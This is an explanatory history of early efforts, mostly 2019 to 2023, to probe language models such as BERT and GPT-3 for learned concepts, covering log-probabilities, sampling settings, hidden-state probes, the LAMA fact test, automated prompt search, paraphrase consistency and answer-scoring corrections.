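# Early probing of language models for latent concepts, 2021 to 2023

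## What probing for latent concepts meant, and who did it

Probing a language model for latent concepts means looking for distinctions that the model learned from its training text, although nobody trained it to report them. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It might, for example, learn to distinguish true from false or polite from rude. Between 2021 and 2023, hobbyists, forum writers and academics looked for such concepts in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that OpenAI had announced in May 2020, and in several smaller models. Hardly any of them could trace how a model computed its answers, so they wrote prompts, drew hundreds of samples, built test sets, gave models psychological questionnaires and, where a model's internals were public, trained small classifiers on them.

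### The basic terms, on one sentence

GPT-3 processed text as tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 entries, rather than as letters or whole words. Most common words are a single token that includes the space before the word, so " Paris" in "The capital of France is Paris." is a different token from "Paris" without the space. *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, a how-to article for developers, cites this as the reason prompts that ended in a stray space tended to produce poor text.

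The prompt is the text that the user supplies, here "The capital of France is". The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A base model has been trained only to make this kind of prediction, not to follow instructions or act as an assistant, so it continues the text. "Paris" is a likely continuation, but so is "a", as in "The capital of France is a popular destination".

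Researchers usually handle these probabilities as log-probabilities, that is, as natural logarithms. Certainty is 0 and everything else is negative. A probability of 10 per cent comes to −2.303, in the example that Scott Logic (2021), a software consultancy, gave to newcomers. The convenience is that the log-probability of a whole sentence is a plain sum over its tokens:

$$\log P(t_1,\dots,t_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

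Researchers can therefore score and compare "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Rome" without having the model generate either sentence.

To write text, the program draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the prompt and starts again. The sampling temperature $T$ sets how adventurous the draw is. The model first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each token, known as a logit, and then

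$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that at $T=1$ "Paris" has a probability of 60% and "a" has 10%, so "Paris" is six times as likely. At $T=0.5$ it is 36 times as likely, and at $T=2$ about 2.5 times. At temperature 0 the program always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

The model first turns each token into an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that represents that token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which updates it based on the preceding tokens. In GPT-J, an open model, the vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 28 layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. By the upper layers, the hidden state at the word "is" must contain information about both France and capitals, or the model could not predict "Paris" from it.

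A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as its input. To build one for truth, a researcher collects many sentences of the "Paris" kind and many of the "Rome" kind, runs each through the model, and saves the hidden state $h$ at the last token of some chosen layer. The researcher then fits a vector of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$, a number between 0 and 1, comes out near 1 for the true sentences and near 0 for the false ones. Sentences that the probe has never met serve as the test. The language model itself does not change at any point. ("Probing" also has a wider sense, which takes in prompts and questionnaires as well, and that is the sense in the title of this section.)

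### Three claims, and what each one needs

The statement that a model "has" the concept of truth can mean any of three things, some easier to support than others.

The weakest claim is that the model's answers track the concept. The evidence for it is behavioural, meaning it comes only from inputs and outputs. The model should prefer "Paris" to "Rome" as the capital of France and do as well on Chad and Bhutan, and the result should hold when the prompt is reworded. "Paris" and "France" appear together so often that a program counting only neighbouring words would pass, so a good test includes harder items like Australia, where the most famous city is the wrong answer. Failing such items is much less informative than passing them, because a different prompt might have succeeded.

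A stronger claim is that the concept is decodable, meaning that a separate classifier can recover it from the hidden states, whether or not the model uses it. Showing this requires access to the hidden states and a probe that does well on new examples. It also requires a baseline, because the probe is itself trained and can learn a pattern that owes little to the model's training. In *Mechanistic?*, a short history of the field, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall that, without careful design, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. A high score from such a method gives no evidence about what the model learned. Later designs accounted for the probe's complexity or restricted the probe to simple geometric mappings.

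The strongest claim is that the model causally uses the concept. To support it, the researcher must change the information inside the model and check that the output changes as predicted. A change of the same size in a random direction should not have the same effect. If it does, the experiment has shown only that the model is easy to disturb.

Work on spelling in GPT-J illustrates the difference between information that can be decoded from a model and information the model uses. Watkins (2024), in *' petertodd''s last stand*, describes this work, done with Joseph Bloom. GPT-J receives tokens rather than individual letters, yet linear probes on its token embeddings could identify a token's first letter with more than 97 per cent accuracy across nearly the whole vocabulary. From this result Watkins concluded only that GPT-J might plausibly use the probes' directions when it spells. Watkins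 and Bloom then altered the embedding of "broccoli". When they moved it away from the probe's direction for B, GPT-J gave the word a different first letter, and moving it towards the direction for K could make GPT-J spell it with a K, in both cases "with some interesting qualifications". These interventions are evidence that GPT-J uses the directions, which the probes' accuracy alone was not, but they fall somewhat short of proving that it relies on them when the embedding is unaltered.

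The claims also do not form a strict hierarchy. A base model that continues an essay by a confused author will write falsehoods, because falsehoods are the likely continuation, but its hidden states may still separate true statements from false ones well. That possibility accounted for much of the appeal of probing hidden states.

### What people had access to

Access to a model determined which of these claims people could test, and access to GPT-3 was narrow. OpenAI (2020) opened its API, a "text in, text out" interface through which customers' programs send requests to the company's computers, as a private beta on 11 June 2020. OpenAI gave three reasons for not releasing the weights (the model's parameters): income from the API would pay for research, few others could afford to run models of that size, and the company could cut off misuse of the API but not of a publicly released model.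 Tens of thousands of people applied to its programme for academics, which had a "very limited number" of places and gave priority to research on fairness and representation.

The free period ended on 1 October 2020, when users had to choose among four pricing plans. The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API* took the details from a Reddit post by Gwern Branwen, a writer whose experiments with GPT-3 attracted many others to the model. OpenAI kept a waiting list until 18 November 2021, when it dropped the list for developers in supported countries (OpenAI, 2021). Price was a smaller obstacle than the waiting list, at least later on. The last listed price for the largest model, davinci, was $20 per million tokens, so a test of a thousand questions at fifty tokens each cost about a dollar.

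GPT-3 returned text and, according to OpenAI's documentation, log-probabilities for at most the five most likely tokens at each position, plus the token actually drawn. If "Rome" ranked ninth after "The capital of France is", it did not appear in the list, though a user could still get its score by submitting the finished sentence. OpenAI did not offer access to embeddings or hidden states. The strongest evidence outsiders could gather was therefore that GPT-3's answers tracked a concept.

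People without an invitation to the GPT-3 API could use the model through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game from the company Latitude. The game's "Dragon" setting ran on GPT-3. Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020) reported that it cost $10 a month. One artist, still waiting for API access, used the game to ask GPT-3 what kind of art to make and put the replies online as *GPT-3 Ceramics Art*.

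The game was unreliable for experiments. Harth (2020), in *The “AI Dungeons” Dragon Model is heavily path dependent*, used it to test GPT-3 on ethics. In his test, an interview, a utilitarian philanthropist had to choose between a button that kills ten random people and a button that saves ten children from malaria. When Harth built up the interview turn by turn, seven of ten replies chose to save the children and the other three were non-answers. When he pasted in the same interview as a single prompt, only one reply in ten recommended saving the children, and it named the wrong button first. Two others recommended pressing both buttons. The difference was puzzling because the model predicts the next token from the text so far, so its output should not depend on who typed that text.

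Nick Walton, the game's maker, gave the explanation on Twitter (nickwalton00, 2020). To stop people from using the game to get free access to OpenAI's API, Latitude had the older and much weaker GPT-2 write the first reply to any custom prompt, so Harth's pasted interviews had tested GPT-2. Walton added that Latitude had tuned its GPT-3 on text adventures, disabled certain tokens, and given the model only about the last thousand tokens of the story. Findings from AI Dungeon in that period therefore apply to this whole setup and may not hold for GPT-3 alone.

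Anyone could download the weights of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in full in 2019, or GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that the volunteer group EleutherAI released in 2021, and then read or change every number in them. But GPT-3, whose weights were not public, was more than a hundred times larger than the largest GPT-2 and nearly thirty times larger than GPT-J. The smaller models often did not show the GPT-3 behaviour that people most wanted to explain.

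On 6 July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would retire its older text-completion models, including GPT-3, in six months. By then, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, its chat interface accounted for 97 per cent of GPT usage through the API. On 4 January 2024 OpenAI shut down the four GPT-3 base models (ada, babbage, curie and davinci) and the instruction-following versions. It redirected requests for the old base models to new ones, babbage-002 and davinci-002, so an old experiment could run without an error message and return results from a different model. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's running list of retirements, later gave 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for the replacements too, and a subsequent edition no longer includes them among the models awaiting shutdown.

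Some results had become unrepeatable even earlier. In late 2023 Watkins reran prompts from January of that year on the same named model at temperature 0. One prompt had produced the same insult every time in January, but now the insult appeared in about 3 per cent of runs. In the rest, the model repeated a string as requested, which Watkins had thought it could not do. He asked OpenAI for continued research access, arguing that GPT-2 and GPT-J were not deep enough to show his effects reliably and that the base version of GPT-4 was not available for study. Readers today can check the reasoning in many GPT-3 papers and posts from these years and look at the saved outputs, but they cannot rerun the experiments.

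### Three groups of people

The hobbyists wrote for forums, especially LessWrong, a site about reasoning and the risks from AI, and shared findings on Discord, Reddit and Twitter. Harth's button experiment is typical. Harth posed a precise question, took ten samples per condition, and got an answer in the comments. Not all of the hobbyists were strictly amateurs, since Watkins had a grant and a desk in a training programme for AI safety researchers.

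A second community, specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, had been at work for longer. As early as 2016, they began to publish focused analyses of what neural networks learn about grammar, mostly studying designs older than the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3. They wrote for peer-reviewed venues. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, first met in 2018, and in 2020 the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics gave the subject its own track. Probes for hidden states came from this community, as did most of the early warnings about them.

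The circuits researchers came from the study of image recognition. Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published a series of articles, the Circuits thread, on the website Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. They tried to explain small groups of artificial neurons by the weights that connect them. Several of them then moved to the AI company Anthropic and turned to language. A wider community grew up around this work. Many of its members came from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning, and often joined out of concern that advanced AI might endanger humanity. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that, until the middle of 2023, the community shared most of its research on blogs, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Some members argued against publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities.

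So the circuits researchers and the hobbyists read the same forums, while many NLP academics did not know the newer community existed and later complained that it was rediscovering their results. This account comes from Saphra and Wiegreffe, who write from the NLP side. They classify papers by their lead authors' background and networks, so the division between the two communities partly reflects their choice of criteria.

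### In what sense this came before mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability was already under way during this period. Olah coined the term, which first appeared in public in the Circuits thread in 2020, to set the work apart from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. In 2021 the Anthropic group applied the term to transformers and defined it explicitly, comparing the task to a programmer reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. The first circuits work on transformers happened at the same time as the prompting of GPT-3. Tools that could find concepts inside large models came later, in particular sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite hidden states as a few active features out of many. These caught on from 2023.

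The word "mechanistic" has also moved. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four senses:

1. In the narrow technical sense, the research explains a network through its causal mechanisms, at the level of the representations between input and output.
2. In the broad technical sense, it is any research that describes a model's internals, whether weights or activations (the values that the network computes as it runs).
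3. In the narrow cultural sense, it is whatever comes out of the community that formed around the circuits work.
4. In the broad cultural sense, it is all research on interpretability, especially of language models.

The narrow technical sense excludes most of the early probing. It rules out behavioural tests, which examine only inputs and outputs, and purely correlational work, such as a probe that predicts a label without a supporting intervention. Some researchers would also require a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads, a celebrated early result, are components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help to predict whatever followed it. Even they would fail this stricter standard, because they form only part of the path.

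The term "mechanistic interpretability" has since broadened. *What did "scheming" and "mech interp" mean pre-2023?*, a guide for newcomers who read old forum posts, compares definitions from 2022 and early 2023, which all concern reverse engineering, with a current one, "using model internals to understand or explain behavior". The older programme is now called "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability. One commenter thought it perverse to apply the term to linear probes that have nothing to do with mechanisms. The current definition nonetheless includes a truth probe from 2022, though it still excludes a list of prompts for GPT-3.

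## Fill-in-the-blank prompts and answer probabilities

A cloze prompt is a sentence with a blank for the model to fill, such as "Dante was born in ___". From 2019, NLP researchers used such prompts to measure how many facts language models had learned from their training text. Answers about facts are easier to score than answers about a concept like rudeness, so the basic disputes over what a wrong answer to a prompt proves and how far to trust a right one arose early in this work and drew on measurements.

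### The LAMA test

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, introduced the best-known test, LAMA, short for "language model analysis". The strongest model they tried was BERT, which Google had released in 2018. BERT's training consists of restoring words that the training program has hidden at random positions, using the text on both sides. Filling a blank is therefore the task BERT already practises, whereas a GPT-style model handles a blank easily only at the end of a sentence. The test has four steps:

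1. The researchers take a fact in the form of a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). The largest part of LAMA, known as T-REx, has 34,039 facts in 41 relations from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia.
2. They write one template per relation, here "[S] was born in [O]". A program inserts the subject and replaces the object with a blank.
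3. The model gives a probability to each of about 21,000 candidate tokens, the ones that all the compared models have in their vocabularies. Only facts whose object is a single token are eligible.
4. The fact scores 1 if the right object comes first and 0 otherwise. The researchers average the scores within each relation and then across relations. The result is "precision at one", or simply accuracy.

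The smaller BERT (110 million parameters) scored 31.1 per cent on T-REx and the larger one (340 million) scored 32.3. A program that ignores the subject and always gives the most common object for the relation would score 22.0. The larger model scored 74.5 per cent on one-to-one relations such as "capital of", but only 24.3 on many-to-many relations such as "shares border with".

An answer counted as correct only if the model ranked the expected word first. For the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, the larger BERT gave Rome and Florence log-probabilities that both round to −1.8, or about 17 per cent each. It ranked Rome slightly ahead of Florence, the correct answer, and so scored zero. It also scored zero on "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", where it put "dogs" first at about 74 per cent and the expected answer, "dog", third at about 9 per cent. The correct answer was among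 BERT's top ten in around 60 per cent of cases.

### Why a failed prompt proves little

Petroni and colleagues tried alternative templates for some relations and found that some did better and others worse. They therefore described their scores as a lower bound on what the models know. If $c_t(f)$ is 1 when wording $t$ draws out fact $f$ and 0 when it does not, then for any single wording

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{f} c_t(f)\;\le\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{f}\max_{t'} c_{t'}(f)$$

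The right-hand side is the share of facts that at least one wording can draw out. Nobody can try every wording, so the test measures only the left-hand side.

LAMA's template for citizenship, "[X] is ___ citizen", calls for an adjective in the blank, but the answer key lists countries. For Jens Evensen, BERT filled in "Danish", while the expected answer was "Norway". The smaller BERT got none of 966 citizenships right with this template, but 41.5 per cent right with "[X] is a citizen of ___", according to the breakdown by relation in Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*.

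The argument's weak point is that it treats every right answer as knowledge. Petroni and colleagues conceded that BERT might have learned which words often occur together without "understanding" the sentences. A lucky guess raises the left-hand side of the inequality too, and the 22 per cent baseline suggests that luck could account for a good part of the score.

### Searching for better prompts

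If the hand-written templates were the problem, better ones should raise the bound. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) created new prompts by mining Wikipedia for sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known fact and keeping the words that link them, so that "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" yields "x was born in y". They also paraphrased existing prompts by translating them into German and back. They chose among the results using a training set of several hundred facts per relation, none of which appeared in the test.

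With the best single prompt for each relation, the smaller BERT's accuracy rose from 31.1 to 34.1 per cent. The often-quoted 39.6 per cent comes from combining mined and hand-written prompts, using weights fitted on the training facts. Combinations based on paraphrases reached at most 37.3 per cent. Small edits sometimes had a large effect. For example, changing "plays in" to "plays at" in the template for an athlete's position added 23.2 percentage points. If Jiang and colleagues had been able to pick the right prompt for each fact, accuracy would have reached 52.6 per cent.

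AutoPrompt, by Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, dispenses with human wording altogether. A prompt consists of the subject, five or seven "trigger" tokens and the blank. All triggers start out as blanks themselves. At each step, the program takes one trigger and computes the gradient of the right answers' log-probability with respect to that trigger's embedding, which gives the direction in which a small change to the embedding would help most. It then scores every token $w$ in the vocabulary by

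$$e_w\cdot\nabla\log p(\text{right answer}\mid\text{prompt})$$

where $e_w$ is the token's embedding. This is only an estimate of how much the swap would help, so the program runs the model on the highest-scoring tokens and keeps the best. After many rounds the prompt for the kind of music a person plays read "Hall Overton fireplacemade antique son alto ___". Accuracy on LAMA reached 43.3 per cent.

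The same method also worked on concepts other than facts. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, separated positive from negative film reviews with 85.2 per cent accuracy when the prompt ended in "this movie was ___". With the triggers "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", accuracy rose to 91.4 per cent. On two other tasks, one of them recognising paraphrases, neither kind of prompt did much better than chance, but Shin and colleagues declined to conclude that BERT lacks the concepts. The method needs the model's weights to compute gradients, so outsiders could not run it on GPT-3.

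### When the prompt learns the answers

A prompt tuned on a thousand facts might pick up patterns common to facts of that kind, which would make a higher score weaker evidence about BERT. Zhong and colleagues showed that some facts do help predict others, at least on Wikidata. They trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts how often the words in a subject's name occur with each answer, on the facts Shin and colleagues had used for training. It got 24.6 per cent of LAMA right without a language model. It had apparently learned to predict that anything with "football" in its name is a member of FIFA, and that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe.

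To test whether prompts can exploit such patterns, Zhong and colleagues tuned them on an untrained network with BERT's architecture but random parameters. This network contains no facts, so anything it gets right must come from the tuning. NLP researchers had already used similar controls for classifiers trained on hidden states. Zhong and colleagues also introduced OptiPrompt, a stronger search method that adjusts the trigger vectors directly and does not require them to correspond to real tokens. With OptiPrompt, the trained BERT gave the correct answer for 50.8 per cent of the facts in a slightly reduced version of LAMA, and the untrained one did so for 19.9 per cent. The untrained network got nearly all of these right by producing the most common answer for the relation.

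AutoPrompt scored 0.0 per cent on the untrained network, probably because that network is harder to optimise. On the trained BERT, it found prompts for six relations that produced the most common answer more than 95 per cent of the time. One of them, "[X] explorers voting municipal → consecrated ___", gave "bishop" for every office-holder in the test. Shin and colleagues had tried to prevent this by barring proper nouns and known answers from the prompts. A score of zero on the untrained network therefore does not show that a method avoids this problem.

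Zhong and colleagues then split the test into easy and hard facts. They used the naive Bayes classifier and two BERTs, one partly and one wholly randomised before being trained on the same facts as the classifier. A fact counts as easy if any of these three models could predict it, and hard otherwise.

| Accuracy (per cent) | Hand-written (LAMA) | Paraphrased (Jiang and colleagues) | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
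|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy facts (10,546) | 41.5 | 47.0 | 68.2 | 75.6 |
| Hard facts (23,493) | 24.3 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 33.0 |
| All facts (34,039) | 31.1 | 34.1 | 42.2 | 48.6 |

AutoPrompt beats the hand-written prompts by 26.7 points on the easy facts but by only 2.4 on the hard ones, so most of the apparent new knowledge was of facts that a simple model could have guessed. OptiPrompt gains 8.7 points on the hard facts, which is better evidence that BERT stored more than the original templates revealed. However, Zhong and colleagues caution that some other method might be able to guess the "hard" facts too.

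The relation "religion" had one of the largest gains and shows both effects. The paraphrased prompts raised accuracy from 0.6 to 59.8 per cent. Of the 473 people in the test, 254 belong to the religion that was most common in the training facts, and accuracy for them rose from zero to 80.7 per cent. Accuracy for the other 219 also rose, from 1.4 to 35.6 per cent, which a prompt could not achieve by favouring the most common answer.

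Even a hand-written prompt can favour certain answers. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built WIKI-UNI, a test that uses the same 41 relations as LAMA but in which every possible answer to a relation appears equally often. With the original templates, the larger BERT scored 30.4 per cent on LAMA and 16.5 per cent on WIKI-UNI. Its predictions hardly adjusted to the even spread of answers. On average, its five most frequent predictions for a relation accounted for 52 per cent of the WIKI-UNI questions, while the five most frequent correct answers accounted for under 8 per cent.

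Cao and colleagues also hid the subject, leaving "___ was born in ___", and looked at what BERT predicted for the final blank. In more than half of the relations, the distribution of these predictions correlated above 0.6 with the distribution for the full prompts. The closer a prompt's subject-free predictions were to LAMA's answer key, the better that prompt scored. This explains why, when BERT was tested on where people worked, "x was born in y" scored 40.3 per cent and "x used to work in y" only 11.0. They concluded that BERT was mostly making guided guesses and was not a reliable source of facts.

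That conclusion seems right about reliability but slightly overstates how much BERT is guessing. Always giving the most common answer would score less than 2 per cent on WIKI-UNI, so BERT's score of 16.5 per cent must depend on the subject in some way, if only through clues in the name. WIKI-UNI also has more questions with rare answers, and Petroni and colleagues found that BERT does worse on objects that its training text mentions less often. Some of the fall in accuracy may therefore reflect real gaps in BERT's knowledge.

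### Agreement across paraphrases

Asking for the same fact in several wordings can help show whether a model has stored it or answered correctly only because of how the prompt was phrased. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) wrote and checked 328 templates for 38 relations and compared the answers for each pair of paraphrases. For example, "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___" should produce the same network. They made the task easier by restricting the candidates to objects that occur with the relation, so BERT could not answer "tv".

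The larger BERT gave the same answer to both prompts in 61.1 per cent of the pairs. It was right on 48.1 per cent of the facts with the original LAMA template, on 65.7 per cent with at least one paraphrase, and on 29.5 per cent with every paraphrase. Consistency alone is not evidence of knowledge, since a program that always gave the most common answer would be perfectly consistent. But BERT was more consistent on facts it got right at least once (65.2 per cent) than on those it never got right (48.1 per cent), as one would expect if some of the right answers came from stored facts.

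These results leave open whether BERT knew 66 per cent of the facts or 30 per cent. No paraphrase could retrieve some of the facts, which Elazar and colleagues took as evidence that much of the dataset was not stored in the models. Nine failed prompts are stronger evidence of this than one, but a different prompt might still succeed, so the results remain a lower bound on what the models store. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) repeated the test with more prompts and newer models, and found that models hold more facts than the best single template reveals. It also found that instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, harms the recall of facts.

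*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) calls the two readings encoding and knowledge. A model encodes a fact if it reproduces it in at least one context, for example when given the original source text up to the answer. It knows the fact only if it answers correctly across phrasings and in both directions of the relation. By these definitions, 65.7 per cent is closer to a measure of encoding and 29.5 per cent to a measure of knowledge. The paper's subtitle states its main conclusion, "Recall Is the Bottleneck for Parametric Factuality", where "parametric" means stored in the model's parameters.

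### Scoring whole answers

LAMA accepts only one-token answers, and most interesting answers are longer. To score a longer answer $a$, a researcher can place it after the question $q$ and add up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens to get $\log P(a\mid q)$. The option with the highest total counts as the model's choice. Safavi and Koutra (2021), in *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, reviewed such methods and found them promising for multiple-choice questions, though small changes to the text could shift the scores. Every additional token lowers the total, which penalizes longer answers, so many researchers divide the total by the number of tokens.

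Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that different names for the same thing split the probability between them, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. If a model divides its probability between "computer" and "PC", and only "computer" is among the options, a wrong option with no synonyms may get a higher probability than the right one. The bulldog question in LAMA, where "dogs" got a higher probability than "dog", is a small example.

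Their correction asks how much the question raises an answer's probability. The researcher scores the answer again after a neutral text $d$ that fits the task but leaves out the question, such as "Answer:", and subtracts:

$$S_{\text{corrected}}(a)=\log P(a\mid q)-\log P(a\mid d)$$

Suppose the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". The probabilities in this example are invented. After the question, the model assigns "whirlpool" a probability of 0.01 and then "bath" 0.8, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, or −4.61 − 0.22 = −4.83 in natural logarithms. "Puddle" has a probability of 0.012. Most of the remaining probability goes to answers that are not among the options, including "jacuzzi" with 0.25 and "hot tub" with 0.15. When the prompt is only "Answer:", without the question, "whirlpool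 bath" has a probability of 0.00001 and "puddle", a more common expression, has 0.0001.

| Option | Log-probability after the question | Log-probability after "Answer:" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| whirlpool bath | −4.83 | −11.51 | 6.68 |
| puddle | −4.42 | −9.21 | 4.79 |

The model chooses "puddle" by the plain score. But the question makes "whirlpool bath" 800 times as likely and "puddle" only 120 times as likely, so the model chooses "whirlpool bath" by the corrected score.

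The correction favors options that start out improbable and become more probable, rather than adding up the probabilities of synonyms. This can also help a rare wrong answer on the right topic. The result also depends on the choice of neutral text. If a researcher could list every synonym, it would be better to sum their probabilities. In this example, "whirlpool bath", "jacuzzi" and "hot tub" have a combined probability of 0.408.

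There is a simple check for whether any of this matters. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) defines the amount of competition as the probability that each option's synonyms take, summed over the options:

$$\sum_{\ell}\big(P(G_\ell\mid x)-P(\ell\mid x)\big)$$

Here $G_\ell$ is the set of expressions that mean the same as option $\ell$, including $\ell$ itself, and $x$ is the prompt. Competition cannot change the model's choice if the total probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. For example, if two options have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.20, the remaining 0.10 could not close the gap of 0.50. In the bath example, the gap is 0.004 and the probability outside the options is 0.98, so we can learn very little from the plain score.

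### Asking the model and measuring it

Many researchers preferred to ask the model a question and read its reply rather than measure probabilities. To test a grammatical rule, for example, one can compare the log-probabilities of "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here", or show the model both sentences and ask which is better English. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the two approaches on word prediction, sentence plausibility, and grammar, using GPT-3-family models and Google's Flan-T5. Overall, the models did worse when answering questions than when evaluated by their probabilities. The further a question departed from next-word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities.

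The lower-bound argument also applies to questions. A model that gives the wrong verdict on a sentence may still follow the rule whenever it writes, because judging a sentence takes an additional ability. A model can also repeat a textbook rule without following it. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models for a closer link between verdicts and probabilities. By then, asking for verdicts and measuring probabilities both gave high accuracy, but a model's verdicts predicted its own probabilities no better than a very similar model's verdicts did. Even good verdicts therefore do not appear to be reports of the model's own probabilities, and a researcher who wants the probabilities still has to measure them, which many commercial interfaces no longer allow.

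A prompt's layout also affects results, even when the words stay the same. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar and colleagues (2023) varied details such as capitalization, colons and spacing in labels like "Passage" and "Answer". For Meta's open model LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy on a single task could differ by as much as 76 percentage points between formats. The effect persisted with larger models, more worked examples in the prompt, and instruction tuning. Sclar and colleagues recommended reporting the range of results across several plausible formats. Few of the prompting experiments on GPT-3 had done so, and a difference of a few points between two prompts in those experiments may be due as much to layout as to content.

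Newer results suggest that part of this sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks, using twelve prompt templates for each. Much of the variation came from log-probability scoring and rigid answer matching, which can both reject a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly. When a language model judged the answers by their meaning instead, the differences between templates shrank substantially.

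## Free prompting and repeated sampling of GPT-3

Most of the hobbyists who explored GPT-3 had no test set. They wrote some text, let the model continue it, read the result, changed the text and tried again. This free prompting could address questions that do not suit a fill-in-the-blank test, such as whether GPT-3 can distinguish nonsense questions from sensible ones. It also gave people many chances to fool themselves, and two long disputes about GPT-3's common sense depended largely on how each side had picked its examples.

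### The working loop

To get a factual answer from a base model, a user might write a context of a few questions with their answers, followed by the new question and "A:". The user then sampled several continuations and tried to infer what kind of document the model was continuing. If a question about how many eyes a horse has led to a knock-knock joke, the context had not ruled out joke books, so the user added text that did and sampled again. Gwern Branwen wrote an extensive early guide to this method in 2020. He called the method prompt programming because a well-chosen text could now do what had required additional training with GPT-2.

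The output depended on the sampling settings as well as the prompt's wording. Gwern advised a low temperature for questions with one right answer and a temperature of up to 1 for fiction. A second setting, top-p, excludes unlikely tokens. At 0.95, the program draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 95 per cent. A third, best-of-n, generates n complete continuations and returns the one to which the model assigns the highest probability.

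An example with invented figures shows how much these settings can change a result. Suppose a user asks the model for the capital of Australia. With a probability of 40 per cent, the model begins with "The" and continues with one of many wrong sentences, none of which has an overall probability above 5 per cent. With a probability of 30 per cent, it writes "Canberra" and stops. The remaining 30 per cent is spread thinly over other wrong answers. At temperature 0, the program takes the most likely first token, "The", and is wrong every time. At temperature 1, it is right 30 per cent of the time. With best-of-20, it is right whenever "Canberra" is among the twenty samples, a probability of $1-0.7^{20}$, or 99.9 per cent. A reply in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, an early forum discussion of these problems, attributed some of GPT-3's widely shared errors to the combination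 of temperature 0 and a prompt on which the most likely first step was wrong.

However, best-of-n does not select for truth. If "Sydney" had a probability of 35 per cent, best-of-20 would return it almost every time. Gwern found the setting helpful for trivia and reasoning but often harmful for poetry, where it favoured repetition and memorised text. He could not get GPT-3 to write a new version of "Jabberwocky" under any setting. Another participant in the forum discussion pointed out that a model with best-of-n is a different algorithm from the same model without it, so different results should not be surprising. Many reports left out whether the writer had used best-of-n.

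### Reading the probabilities

Users with access to the API could also look at the log-probabilities. Gwern did this to see where a continuation went wrong and how close the second most likely token had been. His clearest use was on parity, the task of telling whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or an even number of 1s. *how well can the gpt architecture solve the parity task*, a question on LessWrong, gave seven worked examples, among them "11 -> 0" and "1101-> 1", and asked how well GPT-3 would do. GPT-3 failed at the task. With spaces between the digits, so that each would be a separate token, the model mostly copied the previous line. The probabilities of 0 and 1 as the next token stayed near 50:50, and Gwern reported that adding more examples made no difference.

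A person who only read samples could easily have missed this. A model that assigns equal probability to 0 and 1 gets half of the strings right on average, and it gets five in a row right about once in 32 tries. A reader would need about a hundred samples to distinguish a 60:40 split from an even one by two standard errors, but could see the difference in the log-probabilities from a single request.

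The result is strong evidence that GPT-3 was not computing parity from this kind of prompt. It does not show that GPT-3 could never do so, and the respondent also suggested having the model write out the count step by step, though calling this "somewhat cheating". The questioner's stated rule also contradicted the examples. The rule gives 1 for an even number of 1s, while all the examples give 1 for an odd number, so a prompt containing both would have supported either answer.

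Parity suits this method because it has only two possible answers, each a single token. With longer answers, competition between different wordings is a problem again. Jacob Hilton, who worked on teaching GPT-3 to express uncertainty, made the same point in TechTalks' *Can GPT-3 be honest when it speaks nonsense?* (2022), explaining that the logits measure confidence in a wording rather than in the claim itself.

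### What a right answer proves

Gwern summarized his experience as "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". He had often gotten a correct answer to a published example of a GPT-3 failure by using a better prompt, so he thought the question was whether any prompt works. He compared the critics to a psychologist who gives an IQ test to a child who dislikes him, since it is easy to fail such a test on purpose but hard to pass it by accident.

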